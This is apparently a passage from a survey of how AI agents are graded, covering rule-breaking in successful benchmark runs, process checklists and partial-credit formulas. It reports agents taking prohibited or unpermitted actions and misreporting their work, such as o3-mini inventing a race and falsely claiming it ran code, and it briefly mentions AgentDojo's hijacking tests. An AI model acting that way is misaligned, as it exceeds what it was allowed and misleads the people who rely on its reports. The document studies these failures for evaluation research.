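Vasudevan and colleagues ran 14 models three times on each task. Of the 921 runs that reached all the required outcomes, 254, or 28%, broke at least one rule. Among these, 164 lacked a permission, 126 acted or made a statement without evidence, and 88 took a prohibited action, with some runs counted in more than one group. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, compared with 66.0% for Grok 4.6. When the rules counted as well, both scored 52.5%. With only 47 tasks, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the two models may not be exactly tied, but more than a third of the Opus 5 runs that reached the outcomes broke a rule.

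Many of the failures seem to come from the models failing to work out how to proceed. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each task, the models' pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, report even higher rates of rule-breaking on τ-bench. They had GPT-5 judge whether the agent in each successful run followed the company's policy, described the policy and the data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. A single fault disqualified the run. Between 27% and 78% of successful runs were disqualified, depending on the model and the domain. In the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi-K2-Thinking ahead.

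Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had disqualified and agreed with it on about 94% of them. Few of the disqualifications were therefore mistaken, but this check doesn't measure how many faults the judge missed. Only 24% to 35% of the faults in those runs were actions by the agent that breached policy. Most of the others were in what the agent said, such as misstating a refund rule or inventing a flight detail. A customer might well care about those, but requiring correct tool calls wouldn't catch them.

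*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring τ²-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One common breach was doing a sum without the calculator tool that the instructions required. In the paper's example, the agent correctly writes that \$248 plus \$259 is \$507. The rule exists because models sometimes get sums wrong, so breaking it is a risk. But failing a run for a correct sum seems harsh unless the benchmark is specifically testing obedience.

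*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion on τ²-Bench's airline tasks. It checked runs against policy rules written as code and found violations in 1 of 152 successful runs in one set and 10 of 189 in another. Violations were rare, according to the paper, because a forbidden change to a booking usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails. But the rate also depends on the model, since 17 of 98 passing runs broke a rule in another study the paper cites. On AgentDojo, which tests whether malicious text can hijack an agent, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation. In 26 of those 71, the forbidden call was the action the user had requested, so the agent couldn't have succeeded without it.

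| Source | Benchmark | What counts as a fault | Successful runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | τ²-Bench airline | breaking a policy rule written as code | 0.7% and 5.3% |
| *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | AgentDojo | breaking a policy rule written as code | 12% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | BABA-Bench | no permission, no evidence, or a prohibited action | 28% |
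| Cao and colleagues | τ-bench | any fault in actions, statements or service | 27% to 78% |
| *Willful Disobedience* | τ²-Bench | breaking any procedural instruction | 83% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, but the rate tends to rise as the definition of a fault gets broader. Anyone quoting one of these figures as the share of "corrupt" successes should say which rules the runs broke.

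Some rules concern the order of steps. *PolicyGuide* (2026) checks whether agents in τ²-Bench's telecom runs identified the customer, diagnosed the fault before trying to fix it, got consent, made corrections in the right order and confirmed the result. Only 17.5% of 160 runs by a ReAct agent both fixed the problem and met every condition that applied. The paper's own system reached 56.2%, though the same team wrote the conditions. Diagnosing before fixing is sensible, but an agent that tries the most likely fix first and succeeds may have served the customer faster. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the phone company really needs the order or only recommends it.

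### Checking the work afterwards

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that people can't trust or correct an agent in a critical job if they can't check how it reached its answer. Without that check, nobody can trace bad legal advice to the outdated case behind it, and a doctor might accept a plausible treatment whose rationale the agent made up.

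They propose that benchmarks come with a compliance checklist of yes-or-no questions about the process. A language model reads the whole run and then answers them. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, and designers can give important steps more weight. In one task, the agent has to find the Formula 1 race that followed the one in which Kimi Räikkönen made a famous radio remark, and add up the points that drivers over 28 scored there. The checklist has 12 questions, such as whether the agent searched for the 2012 race calendar and whether it used code for the sum.

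| Model | Weighted compliance score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | wrong |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | right |
| o3-mini | 25 | wrong |

GPT-4.1 lost marks for adding up the points without code. GPT-4.1-mini followed the process almost perfectly but got the list of drivers wrong. o3-mini skipped the calendar, made up the next race and falsely reported running code. Final-answer grading gives both smaller models zero, although a developer would want to fix different things in each.

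The study is very small, with 15 tasks from GAIA and five new ones. On the GAIA tasks, o3-mini got six right and GPT-4.1-mini five, while their weighted compliance scores were 44.3 and 70.2. A one-task difference is too small to show that the less compliant model is more accurate, but the example does show that a model can score higher than another on accuracy and lower on compliance.

The checklists can also bring back the faults of reference matching. An agent that found the next race named on the page about the previous one wouldn't need the season calendar, yet it could lose marks on two of the 12 questions. Gritta and colleagues recognise that it is hard to write precise questions that still allow different routes. They suggest reading the runs where accuracy and compliance differ, because the agent may have taken a shortcut, the checklist may be wrong, or the agent may have found a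 valid route the designers hadn't considered.

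## How can credit for correct steps be calculated?

The same failed run can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the formula. Formulas differ in how much weight they give to finishing the task and in whether one harmful step cancels the credit for the good ones.

The reference solution for the share order looks up the ticker, adds OMEG to the watchlist, looks up the price, and buys 150 shares at 457.23. In another run of this task, the agent makes the first three calls correctly, looks up the price again, and then places an order to sell 150 shares instead of buying them. The simulator accepts the order. All-or-nothing grading gives this run 0, whether it compares the calls or the final state.

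### Counting the calls that match

The simplest way to give partial credit is to pair the model's calls with the reference calls and count the pairs. If the model makes $P$ calls, the reference has $R$, and $M$ of them pair up, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{M}{P}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{M}{R}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

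The agent that sells makes five calls, three of which match calls in the four-call reference. Its second price lookup is unmatched because the reference contains only one, and its sell order doesn't match the reference's buy order. Its precision is therefore 3/5, or 0.60, its recall is 3/4, or 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67.

Recall ignores extra calls, so an agent could raise it by trying every tool it has. Precision counts every unmatched call as an error, so the repeated lookup lowers it as much as the sale does. F1 therefore still penalises valid intermediate calls, though less than an exact match does. An agent that repeated the lookup and then bought the shares correctly would complete the task but score an F1 of only 0.89.

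*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditKIT, a software library that computes these measures. Developers can require a call's arguments to be identical to the reference, allow extra arguments beyond those in the reference, or compare only function names. If only names count, recall for the agent that sells rises to 1, because the sell order and the buy order both call `place_order`.

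The grader also has to decide which of the agent's calls to pair with which reference calls. Suppose the reference searches for hotels in Paris and then for four-star hotels in Paris, the agent makes the same two searches in the opposite order, and the grader allows extra arguments. The agent's four-star search fits both reference calls, so a grader that takes the first fit may pair it with the general search. The agent's general search then can't match the remaining four-star call, and a correct run loses half its marks. AuditKIT avoids this by looking for the pairing with the most matches. Arora and colleagues read the code of other graders and found that BFCL's grader and two others take the first fit.

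AuditKIT stores the reference as a list of steps, each with the calls that belong in one response, so it can measure how the model grouped its calls separately from whether the calls were right. Parallel recall is the share of the reference's groups of independent calls that the model made together. Parallel precision falls when the model puts calls in one step that the reference separates, for example because one needs the other's result. An agent that makes independent calls one at a time keeps an F1 of 1 but has a parallel recall of 0, which is fair because the agent is slower but not wrong.

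A developer can also list several valid routes. AuditKIT scores each run against the route that gives it the highest F1, and uses that route for the other reference measures. Arora and colleagues call these scores optimistic because the grader picks the route after seeing the run. Adding a route can raise a run's F1 but never lower it, so scores from benchmarks with different numbers of routes aren't comparable. Arora and colleagues treat these measures as diagnostics and use a verified outcome as the main result. If a log doesn't record tool calls, AuditKIT leaves the run unscored instead of treating it as a run with no calls.

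*TRAJECT-Bench* uses simpler versions of the same idea:

- Exact Match checks whether the model used exactly the reference tools, by name.
- Inclusion is the share of the reference tools that the model used.
- Usage checks whether the arguments match.
- Trajectory satisfaction is a language model's rating of how well the calls would solve the request, for cases without a reference.

The agent that sells has an Inclusion of 1 because it used all four tools. If it hadn't looked up the price a second time, it would also pass Exact Match, and only its Usage score would reflect that it sold instead of buying.

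Inclusion and Exact Match can give very different scores. On indirectly worded requests, Claude 3.7 used 55.4% of the reference tools on average but matched the full set only 13.5% of the time. Missing tools and extra ones both contribute to the gap. In one case, a model planning a trip to Zurich and Geneva made an extra call to list every airport code in the database.

The same results give a rough idea of how often name matching fails a run with a right answer. GPT-5-mini got the right final answer on 38.0% of the indirect requests but passed Exact Match on only 15.5%, so at least 22.5% of its runs had a right answer and a different set of tools. Some of those runs probably took another valid route. Others may have called the wrong tools and answered from memory, which models can do according to evidence cited in *TRAJECT-Bench*. The 38.0% could also be inaccurate, because a language model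 judged the final answers.

### Milestones and forbidden events

A grader can look for a few events that any good run must include, instead of matching every call. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) call these events milestones in *TOOLSANDBOX*. Their Apple benchmark has 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools for things like messages, reminders and phone settings.

In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

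1. The cellular setting changes to on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after the setting changes.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after both of those.
4. The message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the right text.

The milestones form a graph, with arrows only where the order matters. The grader compares each milestone with the state of the run at each point and gives the match a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the best overall assignment that respects the arrows:

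$$\text{score}_{+} = \max_{f} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\big(v_i, f(v_i)\big)$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the milestones, and $f(v_i)$ is the point in the run that the grader assigns to milestone $v_i$.

Similarity can be partial for the text of a message, which only has to be close, but the phone number has to match exactly. For a database entry, the grader takes the geometric mean of the fields' similarities, so the whole entry scores 0 if any field does. An order with the right company, price and quantity but the wrong type would therefore score 0. If each reference call in the share order is a milestone, the agent that sells gets $(1+1+1+0)/4$, or 0.75.

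The second price lookup doesn't affect that score. Lu and colleagues leave efficiency out of the milestones and report the number of messages separately. An agent can also get full marks if it tries to send the text, gets an error, switches the service on and tries again. Scoring by milestones fixes most of the problems that extra calls and call order cause in reference matching.

Milestones don't fix all of these problems, because someone still has to decide which events are necessary. If the ticker lookup is a milestone, an agent that skips it because it already knows the ticker loses a quarter of its marks, even if it places the right order. Designers could avoid that by using only changes of state as milestones, but then a task that only reads data would have none. Lu and colleagues say that writing intermediate milestones takes deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision,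 which makes the benchmark hard to expand. One expert wrote the scenarios, another tried to complete them, and the team then ran at least four rounds of tests with models.

ToolSandbox also has "minefields", which are events that must not happen. The grader scores them in the same way as milestones and then combines the two:

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{+} \times \mathbb{1}\left[\text{score}_{-} = 0\right]$$

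The last term is 1 if the run has no similarity to the forbidden events and 0 otherwise. If the designers had made selling OMEG a minefield, the score of the agent that sells would fall from 0.75 to 0. Multiplying the terms reflects a judgement that no amount of correct work makes up for a forbidden event.

Lu and colleagues mainly use minefields for tasks that the agent can't complete. In one, the agent has a function for the difference between two times but no way to find the current time. Calling the function at all violates the minefield, because the agent would have to make up an argument.

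On these impossible tasks, the small model Mistral 7B scored 76.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 42.0. On tasks that need several calls, Mistral 7B scored 9.5 and GPT-4o scored 80.1. Mistral 7B did well on the impossible tasks because it rarely called tools at all, which Lu and colleagues describe as a side effect rather than an achievement. A benchmark that forbids actions in some tasks needs to report those tasks separately from tasks where the agent has to act.

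### Checkpoints and progress

A score based on milestones treats three-quarters of the milestones as three-quarters of a success. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, wanted completion to count for more. Their benchmark simulates a small software company, with 175 tasks such as setting up a code repository or collecting information from colleagues, whom language models play. Each task has checkpoints worth different numbers of points, and programs or language models check whether the agent reached them. The score for a task is

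$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

If each reference call is worth one point, the agent that sells scores $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. A failed run always scores below 0.5. Placing the correct order would have added 0.625 to this agent's score, five times as much as each earlier call added.

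The score also depends on how many points each checkpoint is worth, which Xu and colleagues set by its importance to the task. If the order call were worth three points and the other calls one each, the same run would score 0.25.

The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned $2 \times 39.3 - 30.3 = 48.3\%$ of the available points, averaged over all tasks. The completed tasks account for 30.3 percentage points of that, so the failed runs earned about 26% of their points on average. This can't be calculated from the partial score alone, because a model that completed 39.3% of the tasks and earned nothing on the rest would have the same score.

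Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, measure progress without a bonus for finishing. They divide each task into $K$ subgoals, and after every action the grader calculates the highest share reached so far:

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state after $i$ actions, and $f$ is 1 if that state matches subgoal $g_k$. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for example, an agent in a simulated house has to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. For tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, the grader instead measures how similar the current table is to the finished one.

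Taking the maximum means progress never falls. An agent that cleans the egg and then puts it back in the fridge keeps its credit. If each reference call is a subgoal, the share order's score also stays at 0.75 after the shares are sold. This makes sense for measuring how far an agent can get, but it doesn't show whether the agent left things better or worse than it found them.

The subgoals also assume one sequence of steps towards the goal. Ma and colleagues allow detours between subgoals, but they had to rewrite about 5% of the problems so that each had only one valid sequence. They labelled the subgoals by hand and compared the progress rate with people's ratings of 60 runs for each kind of task.

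*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a language model to judge from a conversation which subgoals the agent achieved, which avoids writing a program for each benchmark. The paper also reports the agent's best progress over several attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. An agent that scores 0.75 once and 0 twice gets the same result as one that scores 0.75 every time. This metric is reasonable for finding out what an agent can do, but not for deciding whether to rely on it.

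### Checklists tied to the task's wording

Someone has to write milestones, checkpoints and subgoals for every task. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) have people write general rules once, and a language model then applies them to each task.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a checklist from each task's instructions and official tests before anyone scores a run. It doesn't see a reference solution, so it has no particular route to favour. Each item has to quote the instructions word for word. A program rejects items whose quotation isn't in the instructions, or which refer to a test that doesn't exist. This produced 713 items for the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether written procedures help agents.

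Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then reads the log of a run and marks each item as yes, no or abstain. Tool results and file contents count as evidence, while the agent's own claims don't. The score is

$$\text{GCPC} = \frac{\text{items marked yes}}{\text{items marked yes or no}}$$

The judge abstains on an item when the log doesn't show whether the agent met the requirement. Counting those items as failures would have separated passing and failing runs more clearly, but Qin and colleagues reject this because missing detail in a log isn't evidence of bad work. Leaving the items out means that a run can get a high score from very few items, so they also report the share of items the judge could decide.

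The official result can then count as one more item in the score. In their example, a run satisfies all nine items according to the log but fails the official test, so its score falls from 9/9 to 9/10. If a run passes the official test, the extra item and every item the test covers count as yes.

The score depends heavily on how the checklist divides the task. Suppose the checklist for the share order has four items: OMEG is on the watchlist, the order is a purchase, it is for 150 shares, and it is at the market price. The agent that sells satisfies three, so it scores 0.75, or 0.60 with the official result. If one item covered the purchase, quantity and price together, the agent would score 0.50, or 0.33 with the official result. Quoting the instructions shows that an item is relevant, but not how many items a requirement should be split into.

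Qin and colleagues tested the method against official results and human judgement. On SkillsBench, a randomly chosen passing run scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one 68.9% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 61.9% when the same judge gave each run one overall score. On runs that both methods scored, they estimated the difference at 5.6 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 11.8), so chance could explain it.

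For the human comparison, five annotators looked at 96 runs from 12 tasks, without seeing the official results or the automatic scores.

| Scoring method | Agreement with people on which of two runs was better |
|---|---|
| Grounded checklist, log only | 73.0% |
| TICK, an earlier method for automatic checklists | 69.1% |
| Grounded checklist with the official result | 65.6% |
| One overall score | 61.3% |
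| The same five questions for every task | 56.9% |

The grounded checklist does best, but it is only about 4 points ahead of a method that requires no quotations. Adding the official result made agreement with the human judgements worse. The annotators saw only the logs, so they were judging how well a run seemed to go, which can be quite different from whether it worked. On average, they gave 8.9 out of 10 to runs that passed the official test and 7.9 to runs that failed.

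The scores were stable when the same judge repeated the grading, but they had a correlation of only 0.615 with scores from a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The method also works less well when important evidence isn't in the log. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, Qin and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful runs on the same task. Both runs got the same score in 58 of 74 pairs, and the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the successful run scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs and lower in only two.

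### Credit for valid calls without a reference

Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, go further and drop both the reference solution and the list of required steps. They designed TIER as a reward for training models by trial and error, but the same formula could grade a run. It adds four terms:

| Term | What earns it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Format | the software can read the whole sequence of calls | 1 |
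| Schema | function names, argument names and argument types fit the tools' definitions | 3 |
| Execution | every call runs successfully | 1 |
| Answer | the final answer is right | 5 |

The schema term gives one point each for names, arguments and types. One invalid function name reduces all three to zero, because the program can't determine which definitions to check the sequence against. Each mismatch in arguments or types takes 0.25 off the corresponding point, down to zero. Kulkarni and colleagues chose 0.25 so that a nearly correct call would keep some credit while each mistake still lowered the score. The program counts mismatches across the whole sequence, so four mismatched arguments remove the full argument point whether the sequence has four calls or ten.

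Credit for execution is all or nothing because a failed call usually spoils the calls that depend on it. The rule is rather strict for an agent that can read an error and try again. A run that recovered from one failed call and got the right answer would still lose a tenth of its marks.

The answer makes up half the total, the same weight that Xu and colleagues give to completion, but for a different reason. When the answer counted for less, models learned to make valid calls without getting the answer right, and training stalled.

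The agent that sells gets 5 out of 10, or 0.50. Its calls are well formed and all run, but the result is wrong. An agent that made a single valid price lookup for some other company would also get 0.50, because TIER measures whether the calls were valid, not whether they relate to the request.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with different rewards and tested it on 766 tasks with tools it hadn't seen in training. The tasks range from ones that no tool can solve to ones that need a chain of six calls.

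| Reward during training | All tasks | One call | Two calls | Four calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and right answer only | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ToolRL, which compares calls with a reference | 67.5% | 90.0% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0% |
| TIER without the execution term | 71.3% | 95.2% | 14.7% | 22.2% | 0% |
| TIER | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Rewarding only the final answer worked for single calls but not for chains of two or more. Before training, the model solved none of these chains unless it saw examples first, so there were almost no correct answers to reward.

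Kulkarni and colleagues' own results leave some doubt about their claim that ToolRL failed because it penalised valid alternatives to the reference. TIER without the execution term scores very close to ToolRL on the longer chains, even though it uses no reference. ToolRL's lack of a reward for calls that run may therefore have mattered more than its use of a reference. The experiment shows that TIER is a good way to train this model, but not that a TIER score of 0.50 is a meaningful grade.

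### Keeping the scores apart

A benchmark can also report separate results instead of blending them into one score. Inspect's *The Agent Company*, a version of Xu and colleagues' benchmark for the UK government's evaluation software, gives a pass or fail for leaderboards and reports the checkpoint score separately. It uses only the pass or fail to decide whether an agent should try again. The agent that sells would get a fail and 0.75, which is more informative than a blended score of 0.375.

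Vaghasiya and colleagues take a similar approach in Tool-Veritas, the benchmark they built after their audit. After each turn, a program checks a set of required conditions on the state, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains an event. The turn counts as complete only if all of them hold:

$$C_{\text{state}}(t) = \prod_{j=1}^{m_t} \mathbb{1}\left[g_{t,j}(s_t) = 1\right]$$

Each $g_{t,j}$ is one of the $m_t$ conditions for turn $t$, and $s_t$ is the state after that turn. The product of the conditions is 0 if any of them fails.

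A language model judges what a program can't check, such as whether the agent explained its actions clearly. The model can fail a run that met all the conditions, but it can't pass one that didn't, so a fluent reply can't make up for missing work.

If a call returns an error, the agent gets a limited chance to correct it before the turn ends. The benchmark records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair, so a recovered run counts as a success but the mistake stays on record. The agent that sells wouldn't get a chance to correct its call, because the order went through without an error.

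Vaghasiya and colleagues ran six models on 70 tasks and compared their benchmark's verdicts with those of human experts. The verdicts agreed on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts would have passed. The agreement is higher than for any of the four benchmarks the team audited. But the tasks and most of the models were different, and the team was evaluating its own benchmark, so this isn't a fair comparison of the designs.

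The state conditions caused at least 17 of the 19 errors, because only two runs met all the conditions and then failed for another reason. The restricted judge therefore had very little influence on these scores.

The strictness affected the comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 66 tasks under the benchmark's grading, four more than MiniMax-M3, but the experts judged that both passed 66. GPT-4o-mini gained the most from the experts' verdicts, rising from 58 tasks to 64.

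### Three runs under each formula

Comparing the agent that sells with two others makes it easier to see what the formulas reward. One makes the first three calls correctly and stops without placing an order. The other repeats the price lookup but buys the shares correctly.

| Measure | Sells instead of buying | Stops before the order | Repeats the lookup, then buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing check of the final state | 0 | 0 | 1 |
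| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Milestones | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Milestones, with selling forbidden | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Checkpoints, half weight on completion | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Four-item checklist with the official result | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 |
| TIER | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Executability (whether every call could run) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the measures can't distinguish between selling and stopping. Recall, milestones and checkpoints count the required things that happened, and both runs are missing only the buy order, so the wrong order one agent placed instead doesn't affect its score. Executability and TIER check only that the sell order is valid, which it is.

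The four-item checklist ranks the two failed runs wrongly for most purposes, since the user would surely prefer the agent that stopped to the one that sold. The agent that sold gets credit for the right quantity and price, even though the user didn't want the order. The agent that stopped gets no credit for either because it placed no order.

Precision and F1 rank those two runs sensibly because they penalize every call that isn't in the reference. This is crude, since it also lowers the successful run's score for a harmless lookup. F1 puts that run only 0.03 above the one that never placed an order.

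Only the rule against selling ranks all three runs sensibly without penalising the lookup. It works because the designers anticipated that mistake. An agent that bought 1,500 shares instead of 150 would still score 0.75 under the same rule, unless the designers had forbidden that too.

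## Does partial credit measure capability better?

Partial credit can distinguish between weak agents that complete almost no tasks, which pass-or-fail scoring can't. But it measures less well how much finished work an agent can deliver. On one rubric for the quality of tool use, the highest-scoring model came second to last at completing requests.

### Twelve steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 12 steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, regardless of how the others went. If every step has to be right, the agent completes the task with probability $p^{12}$. It gets through the first $k$ steps without an error with probability $p^k$, so the average share of steps it completes before its first error is

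$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^{12})}{12\,(1-p)}$$

| Chance of getting each step right | Whole task completed | Average share of steps before the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02% | 8% |
| 60% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 80% | 7% | 31% |
| 90% | 28% | 54% |
| 95% | 54% | 73% |
| 99% | 89% | 94% |

An agent that improves from 90% to 95% per step makes half as many errors. Its rate of completed tasks rises from 28% to 54%, and its average progress from 54% to 73%. These figures all describe the same improvement, and which one is most useful depends on the purpose. A firm that wants to know how many jobs it can hand over needs the rate of completed tasks. If its staff take over at the first mistake, it can use average progress to estimate how much work they will have left. An engineer looking for the weak point in an agent would want the reliability of each step.

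Partial credit uses more information from each run, but in this model, whether that helps distinguish agents depends on how good they are. With 100 tasks each, the 90% and 95% agents differ by about 3.8 standard errors in completed tasks and 3.7 in average progress, so partial credit has no advantage. (A standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the difference.) For agents at 50% and 60%, pass-or-fail scoring would most likely give both a zero, while average progress would separate them by about two standard errors. The case for partial credit is therefore strongest when the tasks are far too hard for the agents.

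### Recovery and uneven difficulty

The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task and that every step is equally hard, but real agents often recover from mistakes. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right at the first attempt and repairs half of its mistakes effectively gets 95% of its steps right, so it completes 54% of tasks. The average share of steps it completes before its first error is also 54%, the same as for an agent that never repairs a mistake. Any score that stops counting at the first error ignores recovery, which was common for some of the agents that Rezaeian and colleagues tested.

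When some tasks are harder than others, an agent also completes more tasks than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 81% on the other half. Its average is 90%, but the agent completes 48% of its tasks instead of the predicted 28%, because most of its failures fall on the harder half.

Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, found this pattern in conversations. Their benchmark has 2,620 problems, each with three requests from a simulated user. The first request leaves out details that the agent has to ask for, and the other two build on what the agent has said. A language model judges whether the agent fully met each request. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, meeting 69.6% of requests. If the three outcomes in a conversation were independent, it would meet all three requests in about 34% of conversations ($0.696^3$), but it did so in 39.8%.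 The same calculation also gives a figure 6 to 8 points too low for each of the other eight models. Gholami and colleagues suggest that some problems are harder than others, or that an agent that finds the right tool early tends to keep succeeding.

Errors don't occur evenly through a run. Fan and colleagues found that the first error on HotpotQA and GAIA often came at the first step, usually because of an invalid call or a poor search strategy. On τ²-Bench, it tended to come after several correct calls. Average progress before the first error therefore depends partly on where a task's difficult step is. An agent that always fails at the last of 12 steps would score 92%, and one that always fails at the first would score zero, though neither ever completes a task.

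### Sudden jumps from steady progress

Compounding also affects how progress looks over time. Researchers had reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, at sizes nobody had predicted. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the researchers' choice of metric had produced these sharp jumps.

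Addition shows how this can happen. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and successive models get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. If a grader gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the models score about 3%, 17% and 59%. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but the score starts near zero and then rises sharply. According to Quanta Magazine, when the team changed the metric for addition problems, they found that larger models got more of the digits right, so the ability grew gradually.

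Later work suggests that the choice of metric explains some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, at different points in the models' training. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability a model gave the correct option, and the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures improved abruptly once the model's average error at predicting text fell below a certain level. Compounding is unlikely to explain this, because choosing an option from a list takes only one step.

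*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied models trained to add numbers that differed only in their random starting point. Only some learned to handle longer sums. The models still fell into two clusters when the paper replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous metric, the error on the worst-predicted token in each answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, at the same point in training.

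*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the original analysis more directly. It says performance on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols still jumps when the metric changes. It also objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps. Four successively larger models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their threshold, although most people would call the last increase a jump.

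A sudden rise in the number of tasks an agent completes is weak evidence of a new ability on its own, because steady improvement in each step can produce it. The rise still matters to people who use the agent, since someone who needs a correct total gets little from four correct digits out of five. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute concerns what a metric means for mastery of the task, as well as the metric's mathematical form.

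### Finished work and half-finished work

In Anthropic's argument for partial credit, a support agent verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. For the customer, that run may end the same way as one that fails immediately, with no refund.

The verification has practical value if an employee can take over, see that the agent has done it, and trust the record. Half-finished work is usually worth something when another person can complete it with less effort than starting again. Whether they can depends on the workplace as much as on the agent. Someone must also notice that the work is unfinished, which is harder if the agent reports success.

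Whole-task scoring avoids these questions by counting only work that someone could use. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) takes this approach, giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

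A client who pays for a finished project can understand a whole-task score of 41.3%. An average progress score is harder for that client to interpret, because a product video that is 80% complete may be unusable. The whole-task score also tracked the improvement well once agents could complete some projects.

Whole-task scoring was less informative at the start, when almost every project counted as a failure. If every project consisted of 12 equally hard, independent steps, a score of 2.5% would correspond to a reliability of 74% per step and average progress of 23%. A score of 41.3% would correspond to 93% per step and average progress of 64%. Freelance projects don't fit these assumptions, so the figures only illustrate the scale of the difference. In 2025, a partial score might have shown that agents were already doing a fair amount of the work, but it might also have led people to think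 that agents were nearly ready to deliver finished projects.

Finishing a task once may not be enough for a customer-facing agent, so Anthropic recommends that developers also measure how often the agent succeeds on every one of several attempts. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three attempts in a row only 42% of the time. For a tool that needs only one good result out of several, Anthropic suggests measuring the chance of at least one success instead.

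### Credit for the easy steps

One objection to partial credit is that agents can earn most of it on easy early steps. Whether they do depends on the task. According to human labels that Fan and colleagues collected, 64% of steps were correct in failed BFCL runs and 47% in failed τ²-Bench runs. The share was only about a quarter in failed runs on HotpotQA and GAIA, where agents often went wrong immediately. A score based on correct steps would therefore give failed runs much more credit on BFCL than on the research questions in HotpotQA and GAIA.

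Qin and colleagues describe an agent that earned partial credit without doing the main part of its task, which was to package some software and serve it from a local package server. The agent got the package's name, version, import and function right, but never built the package or started the server. It satisfied four of the six checklist items and scored 0.67. The checklist would help a developer improve the agent because it shows exactly what was missing, but a user would have nothing to install.

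ToolTurns gives less support to the objection, although all nine models did best on the opening request. They scored 2 to 16 points higher there than on the second follow-up, so early requests earned somewhat more of the credit than later ones, but far from all of it. Part of the gap may come from the judge, which doesn't see the tool results from earlier requests and can wrongly mark facts from those results as invented.

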